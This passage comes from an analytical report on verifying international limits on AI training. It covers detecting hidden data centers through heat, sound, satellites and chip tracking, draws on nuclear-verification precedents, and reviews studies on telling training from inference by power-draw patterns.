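where P is the heat released each second, c the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of water by one degree, v the speed of the current, w the width of the site and d the depth of water that mixes. They took 150 megawatts, a very slow current of 5 millimetres a second, a site 300 metres wide and 35 metres of water. The result is 0.68°C, compared with a natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C in the calmer ocean basins. In summer, when a warm surface layer can keep the heat within 10 metres, the rise would be about 2.4°C.

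Faster currents carry the heat away. In a current of 0.17 metres a second, even a compact site releasing 200 megawatts into a 10-metre layer would warm the water by only 0.3°C, and open coastal currents are usually faster. Heat is therefore a useful signature only in calm, shallow water, such as coves and lakes. Even there the comparison is rough, because temperatures may vary more in a small inlet than in an ocean basin, but a warm patch that never moves would stand out in an average of many images.

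Satellites can track warm water from a large enough source. Researchers followed the plume from a Korean nuclear power station of about 5,900 megawatts for up to 100 kilometres, but that station releases the water at one point on the surface. A common type of thermal satellite takes images with pixels 100 metres wide and cannot see through cloud.

Sound would travel farther but reveal less about its source. The transformers hum at 100 or 120 cycles a second, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. A floating microphone could probably pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometres away, although Teague and colleagues caution that the sound could be about 30 times stronger or weaker than they estimate. The test-ban treaty's hydrophones float in the deep sound channel, far deeper than a site in 35 metres of coastal water. Most listeners would need to enter the owner's territorial sea, which extends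 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum, so a listener could detect it without knowing what produced it.

### A target that shrinks

How small a site the searchers need to find depends on the rule they are enforcing. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, the long calculation that produces an AI model. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision often used in training. If training achieves a third of that speed in practice, the shortest time to reach each limit is roughly as follows.

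| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 year | 10 years | 1,000 years |
| 1,000 | 5 weeks | 1 year | 100 years |
| 10,000 | 3.5 days | 5 weeks | 10 years |
| 100,000 | 8 hours | 3.5 days | 1 year |

Being able to find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents would help a lot in enforcing a limit of 10²⁷. It would be nearly useless for enforcing a limit of 10²⁴, because a site a tenth as large could exceed that in five weeks. The proposal with the lower limit would also require monitoring groups of as few as 16 H100s. Such a group uses about 20 kilowatts, as much as several household ovens, and no method in this section would detect it from outside.

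A kiloton has the same energy now as in 1949, so seismic networks have improved against a fixed target. The power needed for a given amount of computing keeps falling. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times more work per watt each year. After three years, the work of a 10-megawatt site would need

10 / 1.6³ ≈ 2.4 megawatts,

which is smaller than the largest site that Clymer's program missed. After five years it would need less than 1 megawatt. The first three buildings at Google's Omaha data center follow almost the same trend. Centrifuges cut the power needed to enrich uranium about fiftyfold, and chips improving at this rate would match that in a little over eight years.

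Better training methods also reduce the computing needed. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of threefold improvement a year, so that a model needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. If both trends continued, the power needed to train a model of the same ability would fall nearly fivefold a year. In three years, 10 megawatts would become about 90 kilowatts, the power of the container in the first table. An agreement that only banned building the most capable models would be easier to enforce, because those models would still need very large sites.

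The hardware trend helps only an owner who can get new chips. If an agreement kept all new chips under supervision, a hidden site would have only its old ones. Better training methods would still help the site, because they spread as ideas and software.

Owners can also split training across several data centers, as Google has already done with one model. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 sites of 5,000 H100s each doing the job of one site with 100,000, and think a government could hide each of them. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. They suggest that the split might make training 30 percent more expensive, which a state would readily pay, but that figure is an illustration, not a measurement.

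Splitting also gives searchers more chances. If each of the 20 sites had a 5 percent chance of discovery, independently of the others, searchers would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. At 10 percent each, the chance would be 88 percent. Finding one site could be enough to prove a violation, though it would not show where the others were.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

Because small data centers are hard to see, Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory. Fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips that AI needs. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of these chips, three companies make the special memory they use, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. A new factory would be much harder to hide than a warehouse of computers.

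Chips that already exist are the problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Chinese owners have about 1.1 million, and a mixture of small companies and unknown owners has 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

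An upper bound of a million chips is not very reassuring, because that many could fill ten sites of 100,000 or two hundred of 5,000. The bound also comes from a subtraction, like the estimates of Soviet plutonium from krypton-85, so a 5 percent error in the total of 20.2 million would be about as large as the million itself. Knowing who owns the chips doesn't show where they are. A company may own 100,000 chips in a dozen buildings, and a government could order it to move some of them.

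The gap should matter less over time. If every new chip went to a monitored site, searchers would only have to find the chips hidden by the time the agreement began, and those chips would age. The gap would matter most in the first months, particularly if a government had seen the agreement coming and set chips aside.

### Layers of evidence

None of the main proposals relies on remote sensing alone. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, six of the eight proposals include satellites, five include monitoring of power use and five include whistleblower protection. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising for concealed data centers, and also propose using customs data on imported equipment. They accept that small violations may require more precise monitoring of energy use. Their confidence in infrared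 is reasonable for a 100-megawatt site, but a container with 100 chips gives off no more heat than a large shop's refrigerators.

Combining methods can cut false alarms sharply. If satellites and power records each wrongly flagged one building in a hundred, and their errors were independent, both would wrongly flag only one in ten thousand. In a country with a million large buildings, that would mean 100 false alarms instead of 10,000. In practice the errors would overlap, because a cold store has large chillers and also uses power day and night. Whistleblowers and financial records may therefore be more valuable, since their errors have little to do with how a building looks. Requiring both signs would also miss more real sites. If each method independently found 80 percent of them, both would flag only 64 percent.

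The strongest claim that hiding would fail comes from a 2026 essay, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians*. It proposes that chip producers hand over production and sales records, which inspectors would compare with the chips at declared projects, with satellite pictures and electricity data as an extra precaution. Koopmanschap and Barten also think chip tracking would work for new chips. They are less confident about existing chips, and the essay doesn't estimate how many of these the records would fail to locate. A report from Oxford University, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concludes that countries could verify rules on AI work in data centers within a few years, even under pessimistic assumptions. One of its schemes depends on new monitoring hardware, which inspectors can install only in data centers they know about.

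### Do the nuclear precedents fit?

The essay's main precedent is the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. They went to declared bases and did not search for hidden warheads, so the precedent supports inspecting known data centers. Scher and Thiergart borrow an arrangement with the same limit from START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range weapons. Inspectors watched the gates of missile factories around the clock. Gate monitoring could work well at chip factories, although chips are much easier to smuggle out than missiles.

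*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) discusses inspections for undeclared items at declared sites. Inspectors would compare a data center with its building plans and check for secret rooms or areas wrongly described as empty of chips. They would also visit declared chip storage sites to check that nobody was running the chips. These inspections could find unreported rooms, which satellites cannot see, but inspectors would still need a reason to visit an undeclared building.

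Wasil and colleagues cite the IAEA's use of satellite images to check what states report and to plan inspections. They also cite START, in which each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, and they suggest a similar promise for AI. But a ban on hiding equipment from satellites would be hard to define for data centers. Unlike missile silos, which have no ordinary reason to be under a factory roof, computers are usually kept indoors, and some ordinary data centers have no visible cooling fans.

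Uranium enrichment is the closest precedent for hidden sites. Gaseous diffusion plants were very hard to hide, but centrifuge halls are easier to hide, and an exile group revealed the one at Natanz. This weakens one commenter's argument on the slowdown essay that states can be confident about a rival's programme because enrichment plants are very hard to hide. Natanz supports the proposals that include informants, though a small data center has fewer employees who could talk.

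## Whether power and heat reveal what is being computed

To enforce an AI agreement, inspectors would need a signature that distinguishes a forbidden job from a lawful one on the same chips, just as xenon ratios help distinguish nuclear explosions from other sources of xenon. The best candidate is the pattern of power use, because training makes a whole cluster's power draw rise and fall about once a second. Instruments inside data centers can detect this pattern, but there is no public report of anyone using it to identify a job from outside the site.

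### Chips that work in step

Training a large model splits the data among thousands of chips. In each step, every chip calculates how the model should change to fit its share of the data, then exchanges results with the others. It does little arithmetic during the exchange, so its power drops. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new power supply for AI cabinets, puts the drop for an H100 chip at 80 percent within milliseconds. Every chip has to wait for the slowest, so they slow down and speed up together.

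Answering users' requests, which engineers call inference, loads the chips differently. A chip draws a short burst of power while it processes a request, then less power for longer while it generates the answer. Users send requests at different moments, so a burst on one machine often coincides with a lull on another. Total power follows demand, which is usually higher by day than at night.

When machines work in step, the site's power draw swings more than when they work independently, and the difference grows with the number of machines. Suppose 10,000 machines draw 10 kilowatts each, and the power of each one swings by 3 kilowatts. If they swing together, the site's load swings by 30 megawatts, or 30 percent. If they swing independently, the total swing grows only with the square root of the number of machines, as noise does in a seismic array, and comes to 0.3 megawatts.

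### Loads that look alike

Over longer periods the rhythm averages out. Training keeps chips near full power for days or months, so in hourly readings it resembles a "large, relatively firm industrial load", according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). Bitcoin mines and aluminium smelters also run day and night, so a utility could not reliably distinguish them from a training site using hourly records. Inference has a daily cycle, but so do offices, and the cycle would be flatter for a company with users in many time zones.

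Power readings taken several times a second should make it easier to distinguish AI training from Bitcoin mining and traditional industrial loads. Bitcoin machines work independently, and *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) argues that traditional industrial loads lack the fast internal synchronization found in AI training. This is plausible, but a comparison of metered sites would be stronger evidence than an argument from how the machines work.

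The power a machine draws is a poor guide to what it is computing, as an early measurement showed. For *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) studied one machine with eight H100 chips at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. A sensor in the cabinet's power unit took one reading a minute.

| What the machine was doing | Median power |
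|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.86 kW |
| Training an image classifier, 512 pictures at a time | 4.68 kW |
| Training the same classifier, 4,096 pictures at a time | 6.26 kW |
| Training a language model to answer questions about pictures | 7.92 kW |
| Stress test of all the chips and processors | 8.43 kW |

The stress test, which produced nothing useful, drew only half a kilowatt more than the language model. Changing only the batch size of the image classifier changed its power draw by more than half a kilowatt. The researchers took one reading a minute, so they could not have detected a pattern that repeated every second.

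Their result is more useful for estimating how many chips a site holds. Training peaked at about 8.4 kilowatts, or about 1,050 watts a chip, compared with the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts a chip. Patel and Nishball used the rated figure for their cluster of 100,000 H100s. At the measured peak, the servers in such a cluster might draw 105 megawatts instead of 127.5.

### Sensors in the chip and on its cable

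Chips report their own power, temperature and activity. Three experiments in 2026 tested whether these readings, or readings from the supply cable, reveal the kind of work being done. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, used the sensors in a single chip. The researchers fitted a program only to power records of Llama language models in training. The program rated training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, as close to these examples, and rated inference and the training of an image classifier as farther away. Training runs of BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary. An agreement that covered only some kinds of training could therefore face borderline cases.

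Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested many more kinds of work. They made 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, 36 of them cryptocurrency mining, and read nine of the chips' own counters once a second. Their program separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, but it wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other runs. At that rate, a lawful data center with 100,000 chips would have about 3,000 flagged at any time. Accuracy also fell, often below 50 percent, when they fitted the program to consumer chips and tried it on data-center chips.

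An inspector could not simply trust these counters, because the operator controls the software that reports their readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore used a probe that the inspector could own, clamped around the power cable of one H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their program sorted the samples into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

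The easiest part of training to recognize was the update at the end of each step, when the chip rewrites the numbers that make up the model. Inference has no such update, so this is the closest equivalent in the AI evidence to the xenon ratio, which helps distinguish a nuclear explosion from a reactor. But Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, and their probe took ten million readings a second from a cable inside the machine.

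Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe for the narrower task of checking whether a chip is doing what its operator declared. The program learned only from recordings of the declared work (reading prompts, writing answers and idling) and flagged anything unlike them. It caught all 188 episodes of training in the test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate 100,000 chips with a probe each would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

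The method depends on a good reference recording. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip idled. Other faults in the recording can make the monitor miss training, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording and test the monitor on known training work.

### What is lost on the way to the power line

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026), a study at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado, comes closest to linking individual jobs to the load of a whole building. The researchers read counters in the chips and processors every tenth of a second while up to 16 machines, each with four H100s, worked on one job. The swings in power grew in proportion to the number of machines, as expected if the machines worked in step. With 16 independent machines,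 the swings would have been only four times as large as with one.

While 16 machines trained an image generator, their power moved between about 12 and 48 kilowatts. By the study's figures, 16 idle machines draw about 7 kilowatts and 16 at full load draw about 56. The widest swings came when the researchers paused training to generate test pictures, so a large swing does not always indicate a training step. The researchers estimated the load of a whole data center by simulating many such jobs and did not meter a building.

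A job's rhythm is weaker at that meter than at the chips, partly because other jobs have their own rhythms. If one job fills a 100-megawatt site and swings by 30 percent, the load swings by 30 megawatts. If a hundred equal jobs with unrelated rhythms share the site and each swings by 30 percent, the total load swings by only about 3 megawatts.

The meter itself may also average the rhythm away. For a steady cycle that repeats f times a second, a meter that averages over τ seconds keeps the fraction

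|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

of the swing. At one cycle a second, a half-second average keeps 64 percent and a one-second average keeps nothing. A meter that averages over 15 minutes keeps at most 0.04 percent, which would turn a 30-megawatt swing into about 11 kilowatts.

Operators also smooth the load because sudden swings can damage equipment and destabilize the grid. *EasyRider* proposes energy storage for each cabinet, which would spread an 80 percent drop in the load on the grid over tens of seconds. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing software on a large training cluster completely removed the power pulses caused by training. A site can therefore be training even if its load at the substation is smooth.

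Cooling plants add their own variations to the power draw, which follow the weather and the cycling of compressors. They also smooth out the rapid changes in heat that the computing produces. If the cooling water at a 100-megawatt site weighs 1,000 tonnes, a half-second dip of 30 megawatts would change its temperature by about 0.004°C. A thermal image can show that a hall is working, as SynMax's drone flights did, but it can't distinguish one job from another.

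### A simulated meter at the building

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether one meter could still detect the rhythm. Their program cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then looks for a strong frequency that persists from piece to piece and drifts only slowly. Training produces one, whereas inference spreads its variation over many frequencies. The program allows for drift because hot or faulty chips change the length of a training step. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of steady runs, but only 59 percent when the rhythm drifted slightly.

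The tracking program detected at least 96 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the records without a main training run. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A day has 288 five-minute records, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate would give about three false alarms a day at a lawful site. Inspectors would therefore have to look for a rhythm that lasts for hours.

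These figures come entirely from simulated power records. The simulation assumed that the main job used 90 percent of the computing power and that the site's electrical equipment passed on the job's rhythm unchanged. Both assumptions make detection easier. The program also detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other equipment with a similar cycle could trigger a false detection.

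### From outside the fence

Electricity companies already have instruments that could record the regular swings in a large site's power use. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) examined these instruments for the US Department of Energy. The common type, the phasor measurement unit, reports the size and timing of voltage and current, often 30 or 60 times a second. It records oscillations of 0.1 to 2 cycles a second well, and most training steps repeat at a rate within that range. Its filters weaken faster oscillations, so recording those requires instruments that capture the whole electrical waveform.

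Chatterjee and colleagues describe ordinary data centers as having fairly smooth loads and training sites as having periodic ones. A utility could therefore probably tell a large training site from an ordinary data center if nothing smoothed its load. But the study was meant to protect the grid, and it did not test whether power readings reveal what a site is computing. According to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026), researchers have typically assumed a simple on-off pattern for training because they lacked real measurements.

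Reports of grid disturbances do not establish what is being computed. Sentient Energy, which sells monitoring equipment to utilities, lists oscillations of 23 cycles a second near a large electronic load in Texas in October 2024 and of 14.7 cycles a second at a substation serving data centers in Dominion Energy's area. Both are far faster than training steps repeat. Training can also cause fluctuations of 5 to 30 cycles a second within each step, but so can faulty equipment. Engineers traced oscillations at Meta's data centers in 2017 to the voltage controls in the servers' power supplies.

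The largest disturbance revealed nothing about what the data centers were computing. On 22 July 2026 a power line failed in northern Virginia, and data centers drawing about 3,800 megawatts switched to their backup supplies, according to the American Public Power Association. Two earlier events, in July 2024 and February 2025, each involved about 1,500 megawatts. Ting Labs, which runs a network of 1.4 million power sensors, says it recorded the July 2026 disturbance across the whole eastern grid, so outsiders could detect it from thousands of kilometres away. But the data centers switched because their protection systems reacted to the disturbed voltage, whatever their computers were doing.

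### What a meter installed by agreement could add

Satellite pictures of cooling equipment indicate only how much power a site could use, whereas a meter records how much it does use, day and night and under cloud. The meter could show that a hall is idle, that its load follows demand, or that one job has kept power use rising and falling together across the whole site for weeks. An agreement would have to specify where the meter sits and how often it reports, because an ordinary billing meter beyond the equipment that smooths the site's power draw would miss these fluctuations.

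Proof of training would not always prove a violation, because many proposals limit the size of a training run, and a small lawful run can have the same power rhythm as a large forbidden one. A meter helps distinguish them because it also records how long the run lasts and how much energy it uses. By the assumptions in the previous section, 10,000 H100s need about five weeks for a run of 10²⁵ operations, which would use about 9 gigawatt-hours at 1,050 watts a chip.

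Inspectors can estimate the amount of computing from power use only if they know which chips are inside. Even then, the estimate is uncertain because operators can run the same chips more or less efficiently. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) conclude in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone place only a weak limit on how much computing could be hidden.

Meters would therefore be most useful for checking declarations. If an operator declares that a site only answers requests, but the meter shows power rising and falling steadily every second for five weeks, inspectors have reason to ask for the job records or visit the machines. They could then put probes on a sample of the chips, which would give much stronger evidence of what the chips are computing. These checks require a declared site and the operator's consent to the meters and probes.
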